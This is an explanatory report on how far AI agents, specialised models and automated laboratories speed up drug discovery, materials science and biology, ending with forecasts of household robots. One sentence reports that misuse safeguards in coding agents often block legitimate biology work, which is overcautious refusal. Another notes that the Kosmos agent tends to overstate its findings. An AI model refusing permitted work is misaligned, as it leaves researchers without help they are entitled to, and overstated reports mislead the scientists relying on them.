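The most closely watched AI-discovered drug is Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which progressively scars the lungs. Insilico used one AI system to pick the target, a protein called TNIK, and another to design the molecule. It dosed the first Phase 3 patient on 9 September 2026 and called the trial the first of its kind for a drug from generative AI. Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib had entered Phase 3 in 2023, but it came from a different kind of computational search.

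The Phase 2 result was promising, but the trial was small. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 mL more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 mL less, according to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*. Each of these two groups had fewer than 20 patients. The Phase 3 trial will be a far better test of whether the drug works, because it will compare it with a placebo in about 320 patients over 52 weeks.

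Insilico's TNIK inhibitor for IPF will not be a good test of whether AI speeds up drug development. Insilico says it took about 18 months to get from a target to a molecule ready for formal safety studies, a stage that often takes three years or more. The project began around 2019, and the lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the first Phase 3 dose if all goes well. The whole process would then take 10 or 11 years, at the short end of the usual range. Some of the time saved is unrelated to AI, because the company chose to skip a larger Phase 2 trial in China, as Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* explains. Skipping that trial raises the risk of failure in Phase 3.

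Forecasters will also learn little about AI-discovered drugs in general from one result. Suppose a forecaster is unsure whether such drugs succeed in Phase 3 at the ordinary rate of 58 per cent or at 80 per cent. A success for rentosertib should raise the odds of the higher rate by a factor of only about 1.4 (0.80 ÷ 0.58).

### What happens when one stage becomes instant

Suppose a drug takes 12 years and AI speeds up one stage of the work. If that stage took a share s of the total time T and now goes k times faster, the new total is

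T × (1 − s + s/k)

If the stage took 20 per cent of the time and AI made it instantaneous, the total would fall by 20 per cent, from 12 years to 9.6. Making the stage ten times faster would save 18 per cent, which is nearly all the possible gain from speeding it up. To halve the total, AI would also have to shorten the animal studies, the trials or the gaps between them.

Some of that time is hard to remove, because a 52-week trial takes 52 weeks for each patient however good the software is. Regulators can sometimes save more time than better chemistry can. Hill and Stein note that saquinavir, the first drug of its type against HIV, took only about six years because agencies sped up their reviews in response to the urgency of AIDS.

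A faster first stage does not necessarily produce more drugs per year, either. A company that can afford ten trials at a time will still run ten, even if AI gives it a thousand molecules to choose from. It will produce more drugs only if it runs more trials or more of its molecules succeed. Doubling the overall success rate from 8 to 16 per cent would double the number of new drugs without making any arrive sooner. The Phase 2 success rate is therefore more useful to forecasters than the time AI takes to design a molecule.

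### What a higher benchmark score is worth to a forecaster

A jump in a scientific benchmark usually means one input to research has become much easier to produce. How much this speeds up discovery depends on how scarce the input was. Protein structures had been scarce, so when many more became available, biologists quickly began studying proteins they had neglected. Chemists already had more possible crystals listed than they could work through, so adding 381,000 entries changed much less.

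The time needed to check a prediction also matters. A weather centre can find out within days whether a better score means better forecasts, and can start using the model soon afterwards. For medicines, even a large jump in scores is weak evidence about what will happen in the next few years. If a breakthrough in 2026 started a new drug project at once and cut the usual development time of 10 to 15 years by a fifth, the drug would reach patients between 2034 and 2038, provided it was among the minority that succeed.

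## Will general AI agents or specialised models do more to speed up science?

Specialised models such as AlphaFold and GNoME depend on large archives of one kind of data, which most fields do not have. A general AI agent, which can read papers, run code and propose experiments, gets most of its ability from text and code, so it can improve as language models do, even in a field with few measurements.

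Researchers can combine the two by having an agent run a specialised model as a tool. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes the Virtual Lab, in which a team of agents used specialised protein models, including a version of AlphaFold, to design nanobodies (small antibody fragments) that later passed laboratory tests. NTI reports that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex now let researchers run biology software by describing the job in general terms, although safeguards against misuse often block legitimate work.

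### Google's Co-Scientist

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2025) describes a group of agents built on Google's Gemini model. After a scientist states a research goal, one agent generates hypotheses, another criticises them using web searches, and a third runs a tournament of simulated debates between them. A fourth agent improves the hypotheses, and the cycle repeats. Across 203 research goals, the hypotheses scored higher the longer the system ran.

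Those scores come from the system's own tournament, so they are weak evidence that the ideas are good. Human experts saw a smaller advantage when they ranked Co-Scientist's output against that of three ordinary language models on 11 biomedical problems. Co-Scientist did best, but its average rank was 2.36, and four equally good systems would each average 2.5.

Laboratory tests are more informative. The system searched a list of 2,300 approved drugs for ones that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Oncologists picked five of its top 30 suggestions, and three of them stopped leukaemia cells from growing normally in a dish. Those three already had some evidence behind them. One, binimetinib, had shown limited benefit on its own in an earlier trial in patients with advanced disease.

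The researchers then asked for drugs that nobody had tested against this leukaemia. Experts chose three from the list, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. The table shows the concentration that halved cell viability, so a lower figure means a stronger effect.

| Cells | Concentration of KIRA6 (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a leukaemia | 10 |
| NOMO-1 leukaemia | 144 |
| Non-leukaemia control | 180 |
| HL-60 leukaemia | 870 |
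| MOLM-13 leukaemia | 1,750 |

KIRA6 was 18 times more potent against KG-1a cells than against the control cells. But a dose strong enough to work against HL-60 or MOLM-13 cells would harm the control cells first. KIRA6 is therefore an interesting lead for one subtype of the disease, but it is still a long way from being a treatment.

Co-Scientist also proposed targets for treating liver scarring. Experts chose three, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in lab-grown human liver tissue. Across the three sets of tests, 6 of 11 candidates worked. This high rate reflects the experts' judgement as well as the quality of the system's proposals, because experts made every final selection.

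In another test, microbiologists at Imperial College London asked Co-Scientist how certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic resistance reach so many species of bacteria. They had already found the answer but not yet published it. After two days, Co-Scientist's top hypothesis was the right one, that the DNA uses tails from many different viruses to get into new hosts. This is good evidence that an agent can reason its way to an original idea. However, the microbiologists had picked a question they knew had an interesting answer, and their experiments had established that answer.

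### From Robin to Kosmos

Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, contributes to a project over several rounds of experiments. Its literature agents propose treatments, people test them on cells, and a data-analysis agent interprets the results and helps choose the next round. The paper *Robin* (2025) reports a search for drugs to treat dry macular degeneration, an eye disease. Robin suggested helping the cells behind the retina to clear away debris. In tests on cells, not patients, ripasudil did this best of the compounds tried. A follow-up cell experiment pointed to a gene, ABCA1, that may explain the effect. Researchers had previously suggested the same class of drug for the wet form of the disease, so Robin extended a known idea.

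Robin's successor, Kosmos, works on data that scientists have already collected. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, describe runs of up to 12 hours in which about 200 agent sessions share a structured record of what they have found. An average run reads 1,500 papers and writes 42,000 lines of code. The developers convert this into working time by allowing 15 minutes per paper and two hours for each of 166 data analyses:

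1,500 × 0.25 + 166 × 2 ≈ 707 hours

At 174 working hours a month, Kosmos's work is equivalent to about 4.1 months of human work. The scientists who supplied the data gave an average estimate of 6.1 months. Both figures probably overstate the progress Kosmos made, because a specialist who already knew the field would not read 1,500 papers to answer one question.

Kosmos was much better at analysis than at interpretation. Experts checked 102 statements from three of its reports.

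| Kind of statement | Share that experts judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 85.5% |
| Claims from the literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretations combining the two | 57.9% |
| All statements | 79.4% |

Each finding in a typical report rests on about 25 claims, so roughly five of those claims will be wrong. A reader can trace every claim to a paper or a piece of code, but an expert still has to check it. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that Kosmos tends to overstate its findings and to treat statistical significance as scientific importance.

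The paper presents seven findings, three of which reproduce other scientists' earlier results. The most original is about the entorhinal cortex, a brain region that Alzheimer's disease affects early. Kosmos found that, in ageing mice, neurons there make less of the proteins that keep a certain fat on the inside of the cell membrane. When this fat reaches the outside, it signals immune cells to eat the neuron. Kosmos proposed that this is why these neurons are vulnerable. The researchers found the same pattern in another group's data, though it was weaker, and a similar one in data from human brains. All of these data measure gene activity, so it would take a laboratory experiment to show that immune cells actually eat the neurons.

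### Larger searches in 2026

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced what it called its AI's first discovery in molecular biology. About 950 Claude agents searched a huge DNA database and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. According to *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026), the agents worked mostly on their own, but Anthropic's experts do not know what the new system does.

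Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that scientists are still arguing about the result. One objection, described in MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, is that calling the AI the discoverer is misleading because new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing set of tools. For a forecaster, what the enzymes do matters more than who gets the credit. CRISPR became valuable once biologists understood how it worked and could control it. Finding a new system is an early step in that process, and agents have made this step much easier.

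OpenScientist, an open-source agent published in *Nature Medicine* in November, had a stricter test. *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (Frontier, 2026) reports that the agent built a model to predict survival from proteins in the blood, and that the model worked on a group of patients whose data the agent had not seen. OpenScientist's developers say it takes minutes to finish analyses that take people months. Stanford's Biomni turns a plain-language request into an entire research workflow (Ling, *Meet Biomni*, 2026). A few groups have also connected agents to laboratory robots. Chalmers University reports that one such system made new findings about yeast (Wik, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, 2026).

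### Why mathematics moved faster

None of these results compares with what AI did in mathematics during the same months. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, although the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit for the method. The agents could do about 100 years of combined work in that time because none of them had to wait for an experiment, and a computer could check the proof.

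A month later, OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and it solved or made progress on 372 of them (Mowshowitz, 2026, *New Math from OpenAI*). That 9 per cent success rate is excellent in mathematics, because failed attempts use few resources. If the model had instead proposed 4,000 biological hypotheses that each needed eight weeks of laboratory work, one team would need over 600 years to test them, and 100 teams would need more than six.

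Even in mathematics, checking takes some effort. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found computer-checkable proof code for only about 45 per cent of all the manuscripts. But a mathematician can find a sign error by reading, whereas finding out whether a drug shrinks a tumour requires testing the drug.

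Zitnik (2026) makes the same contrast in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*. Methods that generate huge numbers of candidates work well when checking each one takes almost no time or money, but biomedical tests are slow, costly and only partly informative. This affects how agents learn as well as how they search. Developers can train a model on millions of attempts at mathematical problems and reward the correct ones, but laboratory results are too scarce, slow and noisy for the same kind of training.

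The reasoning itself should carry over. An agent that can find a new proof can probably also derive a formula, spot a flaw in a statistical test or write a better simulation. The gains should therefore come first in areas of science that resemble mathematics, such as theoretical physics and the analysis of existing datasets. For example, OpenScientist's hidden patient group let the researchers check a prediction without a new experiment.

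### Are ideas the bottleneck?

Many scientists already have more ideas than they can test, so an agent that produces more of them may not help. Chemists had the same problem with GNoME's 381,000 crystals. A simple formula shows when the objection holds. If a research team tests one idea at a time, the average time it takes to get a confirmed finding is

(d + e) / p

Here d is the desk time spent on each idea (including reading, planning and analysis), e is the time each experiment takes, and p is the chance that an idea is right. Suppose desk work takes two weeks, the experiment takes eight, and one idea in ten is right.

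| Change | Weeks per confirmed finding |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Agent does all the desk work instantly | 80 |
| Three ideas in ten are right | 33 |
| Both | 27 |

In this example, saving desk time helps only a little, while choosing better ideas helps much more. The objection therefore holds for agents that only suggest more things to try, but not for agents that can tell which suggestions will work.

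There is little evidence yet on whether agents choose candidates that succeed more often. Co-Scientist had one success in three with untested leukaemia drugs, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1 to 91 per cent. A proper test would mix an agent's choices with those of experts working alone and have a laboratory test them all without knowing who chose each one. A few hundred candidates would be enough to detect a large difference in success rates.

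Specialised models can raise p a lot within their own fields, as GNoME did when it learned to pick crystals that passed a stability calculation. An agent can reduce d in almost any field, but it may need a specialised model or a lot of relevant literature to raise p.

The formula leaves out skill at the laboratory bench. Experienced technicians know things that no written protocol mentions, such as how healthy cells should look on the third day. Leading language models already outscore experts on written tests of laboratory troubleshooting, but their advice has not reliably improved people's results. An agent working with a good technician doesn't need this unwritten knowledge for routine experiments. It matters more when an experiment fails, because the agent may reject a correct idea without realising that somebody mishandled the cells.

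### Which is better at the same task?

Direct comparisons between general language models and specialised scientific models are rare, partly because the two usually do different jobs. Researchers would use AlphaFold rather than a chatbot to predict the position of every atom in a protein, but AlphaFold cannot suggest which protein to study.

Specialised models seem to be ahead at making numerical predictions from one kind of data. NTI reports that they lead at predicting how active a gene will be and at finding the mutations that change its activity, though further training of competing models may close the gap. General agents are ahead when a task requires combining different kinds of evidence. For instance, explaining how resistance genes spread required connecting facts about bacteria and viruses that no single dataset contained. The division is similar in robot control, where GPT-6 Astra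 beat specialised robot models overall but did badly on precision tasks.

AI companies are now mixing general and specialised approaches. Torres (2026), in *No. 024*, notes that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all sell products for scientists. OpenAI's runs on GPT-Rosalind, a language model specialised in biochemistry, genomics and chemistry, which suggests the company thinks general training is not enough. Insilico also used a mixed approach to choose the target for its lung drug, rentosertib. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) describes the process as text mining combined with several other sources of data.

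### What scientists actually use

By one measure, biologists use general models almost as often as specialised ones. Abrishami's analysis for Epoch AI, *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*, found that 17 per cent of biology preprints acknowledge using a language model, nearly as many as acknowledge tools such as AlphaFold. Acknowledged use has grown faster in mathematics, where the share of preprints acknowledging AI rose from 4 to 25 per cent between April and August 2026, according to Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*. Only 6 per cent of preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

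Acknowledgements greatly understate the use of language models. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) describes a study of more than 75,000 papers, of which only 76 disclosed AI writing tools. The researchers estimated that one in 40 papers that had probably used such tools disclosed this. Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, looked for words that language models overuse and found an excess in 89 per cent of open-access biomedical papers by the end of 2025. A biologist who uses AlphaFold has less reason to hide it, because the predicted structure is part of the method. Scientists therefore probably use language models much more than specialised models.

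Most of that use may do little for discovery. Kobak found signs of AI help in 68 per cent of paragraphs in discussion sections but only 32 per cent in methods sections, which suggests that scientists use it more to present an argument than to describe what they did. Biotech companies report a more even split. The *2026 Biotech AI Report* (2026) from Benchling, which sells them software, puts adoption at 76 per cent for literature review and 71 per cent for protein structure prediction. Adoption is lower for tasks such as predicting how the body will absorb and break down a drug, where the data are scattered and hard to check, and where scarce data seem to limit both general and specialised AI.

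### If experimental data stay scarce

Progress from specialised models would then come in jumps, in the few fields that have a good archive or can calculate their own data. Their timing would be as hard to predict as AlphaFold's was. With modern equipment, scientists who start collecting data now could build an archive faster than protein scientists did, but they would still have to pay for the measurements.

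General agents would bring gains sooner and to more fields than specialised models, because they can use whatever researchers have already published. The gain would depend on how much of the work happens at a desk. If a project needs two weeks of desk work for every eight weeks of experiments, an agent that did the desk work instantly would make research only 1.25 times as fast. If the proportions were reversed, as they may be for a geneticist working with public datasets, research could go five times as fast. Larger gains in experimental fields would require agents to choose experiments much better than people do.

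Over the next few years, general agents will probably do more for science as a whole, partly because they make specialised models easier to use. The biggest advance in any one experimental field is still more likely to involve a specialised model. If neither type of AI gets much more data, theory and data analysis will probably speed up within a few years, while drug and materials development lags well behind.

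## Can automated laboratories produce the missing data?

Automating experiments is one way to get more data. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, machines run them and the results guide the next choice. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes such laboratories in chemistry, materials science and protein engineering. They can run overnight, and they record failed experiments, which researchers seldom publish.

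### How the loop works

Suppose a laboratory wants the recipe that produces the most of some compound.

1. A statistical model, fitted to the results so far, predicts the yield of each untested recipe and how uncertain that prediction is.
2. The software picks a recipe.
3. Robots weigh, mix and heat the ingredients.
4. An instrument measures the product, and software works out the yield.
5. The model takes in the new result, and the loop starts again.

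The usual way to pick the recipe is Bayesian optimisation. As *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) explains, it combines the statistical model with an acquisition function, a rule that scores each possible experiment. A common rule is expected improvement, the average amount by which a result would beat the best so far, counting any worse result as zero. If the model predicts a yield of μ with standard deviation σ, and the best yield so far is f, then

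EI = (μ − f)·Φ(z) + σ·φ(z), where z = (μ − f)/σ

Φ(z) is the chance that a value drawn from a standard bell curve is below z, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at z. Suppose the best yield so far is 60 per cent and the software has two candidates.

| Experiment | Predicted yield | Chance of beating 60% | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small change to the best recipe | 62 ± 2% | 84% | 2.2 points |
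| Untried ingredient | 55 ± 15% | 37% | 3.8 points |

The software picks the untried ingredient because it could do much better than the small change, although it will probably do worse. If the yield turns out to be 40 per cent, the model lowers its predictions for similar recipes. Furnace time can also change the choice. If the untried ingredient needed two days and the small change needed one, the small change would offer more improvement per day. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives a broader rule that also adds credit for the information an experiment would provide and subtracts the experiment's cost and risk.

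### The A-Lab's disputed materials

The best-known self-driving laboratory is the A-Lab in Berkeley, which cost $2 million. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) gave it a list of compounds that calculations predicted to be stable or nearly stable. Software trained on published recipes proposed up to five ways to make each one. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and recorded how the products scattered X-rays, and other software analyzed the patterns. If less than half of a sample was the target compound, an algorithm designed a new recipe based on the reactions observed so far.

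The paper originally reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 targets in 17 days, and called them "novel materials" in its title. About three months later, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that none of the materials was new. They judged that two thirds were probably known disordered compounds that the predictions had treated as ordered, a problem that also affected GNoME's crystals. For other samples, known substances or mixtures of them explained the X-ray pattern better than the target did.

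In their *Author Correction* (2026), Szymanski and colleagues say they meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They re-examined the X-ray patterns by hand, confirmed 36 successes and called four others inconclusive. They also dropped one compound because it had been in the training data. The corrected result is 36 of 57 targets, or 63 per cent, and the title now says "inorganic materials". They count a target as made even if its elements are partly disordered. The two groups still disagree about what some samples contained, but Szymanski's group no longer claims to have discovered dozens of materials.

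The main weakness was in the measurement. The software checked whether an X-ray pattern was consistent with the target, but Leeman and colleagues argue that a chemist must also rule out every known material that could have formed. X-rays sometimes cannot distinguish between these materials, because elements with similar numbers of electrons scatter X-rays similarly. More experiments would not correct such an error, since the software would misread each sample in the same way. In a closed loop, the wrong answer also influences the next experiment and then becomes training data. A second kind of measurement would catch some of these mistakes but slow the laboratory down.

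The problem goes beyond one laboratory. Juelsholt's *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* (2025) discusses a compound that Microsoft's MatterGen model predicted as new, with its elements in separate positions. When chemists made the compound, the elements were mixed.

The A-Lab still produced useful data. Only 30 per cent of its 353 recipes worked, so it recorded about 250 failures. It also catalogued 88 reactions between pairs of substances, which let it skip recipes whose outcomes it could already predict. The algorithm that learned from failures added only six of the 36 successes, while recipes based on the published literature produced the other 30.

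### A language model in charge of experiments

In a larger project, OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments for a robotic laboratory owned by Ginkgo Bioworks, to find cheaper ways to make proteins with cell extracts instead of living cells. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the work in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5 chose the ingredients and their amounts, the robots ran the reactions in plates with 384 small wells, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round. In six months the laboratory tested 36,000 mixtures and produced almost 150,000 data points. The best mixture made a standard fluorescent protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent below the previous published record of $698.

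This shows that a language model can plan thousands of valid experiments. Only two of 480 plates had serious design errors, partly because other software checked every plan before the robots ran it. The result is much weaker evidence that GPT-5 is a good scientist. Costs fell sharply in the fourth round, but by then the researchers had improved the DNA and cell extract and given GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the previous record. They did not run a conventional Bayesian optimiser on the same problem, so nobody knows whether one would have done as well.

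The improvement was also fairly specific to the original protein. When the researchers used one of the best mixtures to make 12 other proteins, only six appeared clearly in a standard test. The cheapest mixture also produced ten times as much protein per litre in a small tube as in a screening well, probably because more oxygen reached the mixture in the tube.

### How long would a large dataset take?

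The main archives of crystal structures and protein structures each hold about 200,000 entries, which took scientists decades to collect. A laboratory that made 1,000 usable measurements a day would need

200,000 ÷ 1,000 = 200 days

The Ginkgo project came close to that rate, but the answer depends heavily on what counts as a measurement.

| What is counted | Number per day | Time to reach 200,000 |
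|---|---|---|
| Ginkgo data points | 820 | 8 months |
| Different Ginkgo mixtures | 200 | 2.8 years |
| A-Lab recipes tested | 21 | 26 years |
| A-Lab targets made | 2 | 260 years |

The A-Lab could probably go faster. Popular Science's *Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab* puts its capacity at up to 200 samples a day, roughly ten times the rate in the 17-day run. The drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week by photographing cells in tiny wells, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, and at that rate it could pass 200,000 in under a day.

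Slow measurements need far more equipment than fast ones to match their daily output. To finish 1,000 measurements a day, a laboratory must have 1,000 × t running at once, where t is the number of days each one takes. For reactions that incubate for 20 hours, three 384-well plates are enough. A battery test of 1,000 charging cycles at two cycles a day takes 500 days, so the laboratory would need 500,000 test stations and would have no results until the first tests finished. Other measurements are limited by cost. At around $100,000 each, 200,000 protein structures would cost $20 billion.

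Narrow experiments also teach a model less than their number suggests. Survey statisticians estimate how many independent observations a clustered sample is worth with

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

Here n is the total number of measurements, m is the number in each family of similar experiments, and ρ is how alike the results within a family are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.05, 200,000 measurements from one family are equivalent to about 20 independent ones, while the same number spread across 1,000 families of 200 is equivalent to about 18,000. The formula is designed for estimating averages, so it is only a rough guide to training a model, but it shows why variety matters so much, as it did in robot training. Data with less variety can still be enough for a narrow goal, such as making one protein cheaply.

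### Data companies and public laboratories

Investors have put large sums into the idea that laboratories can supply AI's next training data. Periodic Labs raised $300 million in its first funding round to build AI scientists and automated laboratories, starting with the physical sciences (Maginative, *Periodic Labs launches with $300M to build an “AI scientist”*). The company says that one experiment can produce gigabytes of data (Datamation, *Periodic Labs Powers Up for 'Scientific AI Advances'*, 2025). The amount of data doesn't show how valuable it is, since gigabytes recorded from one furnace could describe a single reaction.

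Lila Sciences wants its laboratories to check AI's scientific predictions, much as proof checkers check mathematical proofs. Its *LILA's ADVANCED AI* describes using experimental results both as training data and as rewards for correct predictions. The company also claims to have run hundreds of thousands of AI-driven experiments and made thousands of discoveries. Neither company's announcement includes a dataset that outsiders can examine. Companies have good reason to keep such data private, but AlphaFold depended on a public archive.

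Google DeepMind (2025) plans to open an automated materials laboratory in the UK in 2026 that would make and test hundreds of materials a day. At 300 a day, it would take just under two years to reach 200,000 materials. An undated Google DeepMind job advertisement describes the laboratory as still being established.

Public laboratories in the United States already run some automated equipment. Scientific American reports that the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) opened a $47 million Ginkgo system in December 2025 as part of the federal Genesis Mission programme. In a separate project, PNNL (2026) built an AI agent that turns a researcher's goals into instructions for a robot that studies battery materials. PNNL says automation allows 5 to 10 times more experiments than would be practical by hand. NC State's *Self-Driving Chemistry Lab Discovers Catalysts That Can Switch Products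 on Demand* (2026) describes a laboratory that searches hundreds of catalyst recipes and reaction conditions. These gains are useful for particular projects, but a general model of chemistry would need data from many such laboratories in a common format.

### Measured data and computed data

Computers can produce far more data than any of these laboratories. A laboratory making 1,000 measurements a day would need about 300 years to match the 110 million quantum-mechanical calculations in Open Materials 2024. Calculated data are also more consistent than published measurements, which come from many laboratories using different methods. a16z, an investor in Periodic Labs, says that published measurements of the energy released when compounds form are too noisy to train models that predict well.

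But a calculation can be consistently wrong. A-Lab failed in every attempt to make one target, and the samples contained LaMnO₃ instead. The calculations had rated LaMnO₃ as highly unstable, although chemists have often made it. Across all 57 targets, Szymanski and colleagues found no clear relationship between a compound's calculated stability and whether the laboratory made it. Most of the targets were predicted to be stable, so the calculations may still be useful for screening out bad candidates.

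Stability calculations also don't show how to make a material. Slow reactions blocked 11 of the 17 targets that the A-Lab failed to make, and the researchers later made two of those by regrinding the samples and heating them to higher temperatures. Laboratory data are most valuable for questions like this, where existing calculations work poorly. A sensible approach is to train a model on millions of calculations and correct it with a much smaller set of measurements, similar to how robot developers combine simulation with real recordings.

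### Is science short of intelligence or time?

Even unlimited laboratory space would not make every experiment fast. In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that millions of AI systems, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, would speed up biology about tenfold, giving 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. Amodei calls this the "compressed 21st century".

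The argument rests on a small number of discoveries, such as gene editing and better microscopes, that Amodei thinks drive more than half of biology's progress. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many of the discoveries also seem to have come later than they could have. Biologists knew of CRISPR in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Many such discoveries do not depend on each other, so AI systems could pursue them at the same time.

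Amodei does not expect a century of progress in one year, because cells and animals take time to grow and many experiments have to wait for earlier results. Poor data, the complexity of living things, and regulation would also slow AI down. But over time, AI could get around some of these limits, for example by inventing a cell test that replaces an animal study.

Many biologists are more sceptical. Amodei summarises their view as being that AI can analyse data better but cannot produce more data or improve its quality. He replies that AI could also design and direct the experiments. Brad Ringeisen, who runs the Innovative Genomics Institute, told Scientific American that he worries researchers will train AI on whatever data exist instead of paying for better data first. The companies building automated laboratories also disagree about what limits progress. OpenAI says that in much of life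 science, the limit is how quickly researchers can run one experiment after another. Lila's Andrew Beam told Scientific American that most Nobel-level discoveries are "intelligence-limited".

The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks because biologists spent part of the 25-year delay learning what CRISPR does. In 2007, they first showed by experiment that it protects bacteria from viruses. Discoveries that seem overdue in hindsight are also easier to remember than ones that had to wait for a new instrument.

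A tenfold speed-up requires more than faster thinking. Suppose a project takes ten years, split into 20 rounds that each have three months of thinking and three months of experiments. Even if AI made the thinking instant, finishing in one year would require cutting the number of rounds from 20 to four or making the experiments much shorter.

Automated laboratories can help reduce the number of rounds of experiments by testing many ideas at once. If one idea in ten is right, finding a right one by testing them one at a time takes ten rounds on average. Testing 22 at once gives a 90 per cent chance that at least one is right in the first round, because 1 − 0.9^22 is about 0.90. This takes more than twice as many experiments, but that matters much less when robots run them. Testing ideas in parallel does not help if researchers can only think of the right idea after seeing an earlier result.

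The Ginkgo project suggests that work in fast areas of biology could take much less time. Six rounds of 20-hour incubation add up to only five days, but the project took six months. Most of that time went on tasks such as running hundreds of plates, preparing materials and fixing problems, and better automation could shorten much of it.

Medicine is harder to speed up. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect a benefit. That number falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs only about a quarter as many patients. He also points out that regulators approved COVID vaccines in nine months, but those trials could finish quickly because the virus was infecting so many people. However large a drug's effect, a trial for a slowly progressing disease has to wait for untreated patients to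 get worse, unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts the outcome. A tenfold speed-up is therefore much more plausible for research on molecules and cells than for treatments for ageing or dementia.

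## What do forecasters expect, and what divides them?

Amodei's tenfold speed-up in biology would begin only once AI systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners exist, so his forecast gives a pace but no fixed start date. Forecasts about robots more often include a year, but the events they predict differ widely.

In the table below, the forecasts by Elon Musk, Jensen Huang (Nvidia's chief executive) and Jonathan Hurst of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics come from *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, gave his forecast in Patel's 2025 interview, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. Rodney Brooks reviewed his older predicted dates in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026) and gave his view of dexterity in his January scorecard. Metaculus is a website that combines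 the estimates of everyone who answers a question.

| Forecaster | Forecast made | Event | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | January 2026 | Humanoids match human-level ability | 2026 |
| Musk | By October 2026 | Tesla's Optimus humanoid goes on public sale | Possibly by the end of 2027 |
| Metaculus, 161 forecasters | October 2025 | US consumers can buy Tesla's humanoid | May 2029 |
| Levine | September 2025 | Robots run a household without help | 2030 |
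| Metaculus, 19 forecasters | June 2026 | Robots on sale can build a personal computer unaided | August 2030 |
| Metaculus, 53 forecasters | October 2025 | A reliable, general household robot exists | August 2032 |
| Metaculus, 16 forecasters | December 2026 | General-purpose robots can build a small house unaided | August 2032 |
| Brooks | 2018 | An affordable robot can get around almost any US home | 2035 or later |
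| Hurst | October 2026 | Robots do useful work in homes | About 2036 |
| Brooks | 2025 | Robots at work are no longer far clumsier than people | After 2036 |

### Company leaders and roboticists

With less than a month of 2026 left, Huang's forecast looks wrong on any ordinary reading, since Figure's humanoid failed 44 per cent of its household trials in September. Musk's forecast is easier to meet, because a company can sell a robot that does very little by itself. The 1X Neo, a $20,000 home robot, still needs a remote operator for most tasks. Even so, forecasters on Metaculus gave Tesla only an 18 per cent chance of mass-producing humanoids by the end of 2027.

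Levine's forecast is much more demanding. He imagined a robot that would work for six months or a year after its owner told it, just once, when to make dinner and which day to have the laundry ready. Patel pressed him for a date by suggesting ranges, and Levine settled on a median of five years. Patel then inferred that robots could do most blue-collar work by 2030, but Levine declined to estimate what share of physical work they would do.

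In The Peterman Post's *Sergey Levine*, published in 2026, Levine gave dates for an earlier milestone, when deployed robots start improving from their own data. He thought this might happen in 2026 or 2027 for structured jobs and a few years later in homes, which is consistent with his hopes in 2025. But he also said that bigger models and more data do not yet bring predictable gains in robotics, so his dates are judgements rather than extrapolations.

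Hurst's date is about six years after Levine's, even though Hurst is forecasting when robots will do any useful work in homes and Levine is forecasting when they will be able to run one. Useful work should come well before that, so the two disagree by more than six years. Both men work for robot companies, so commercial interest alone does not explain the difference.

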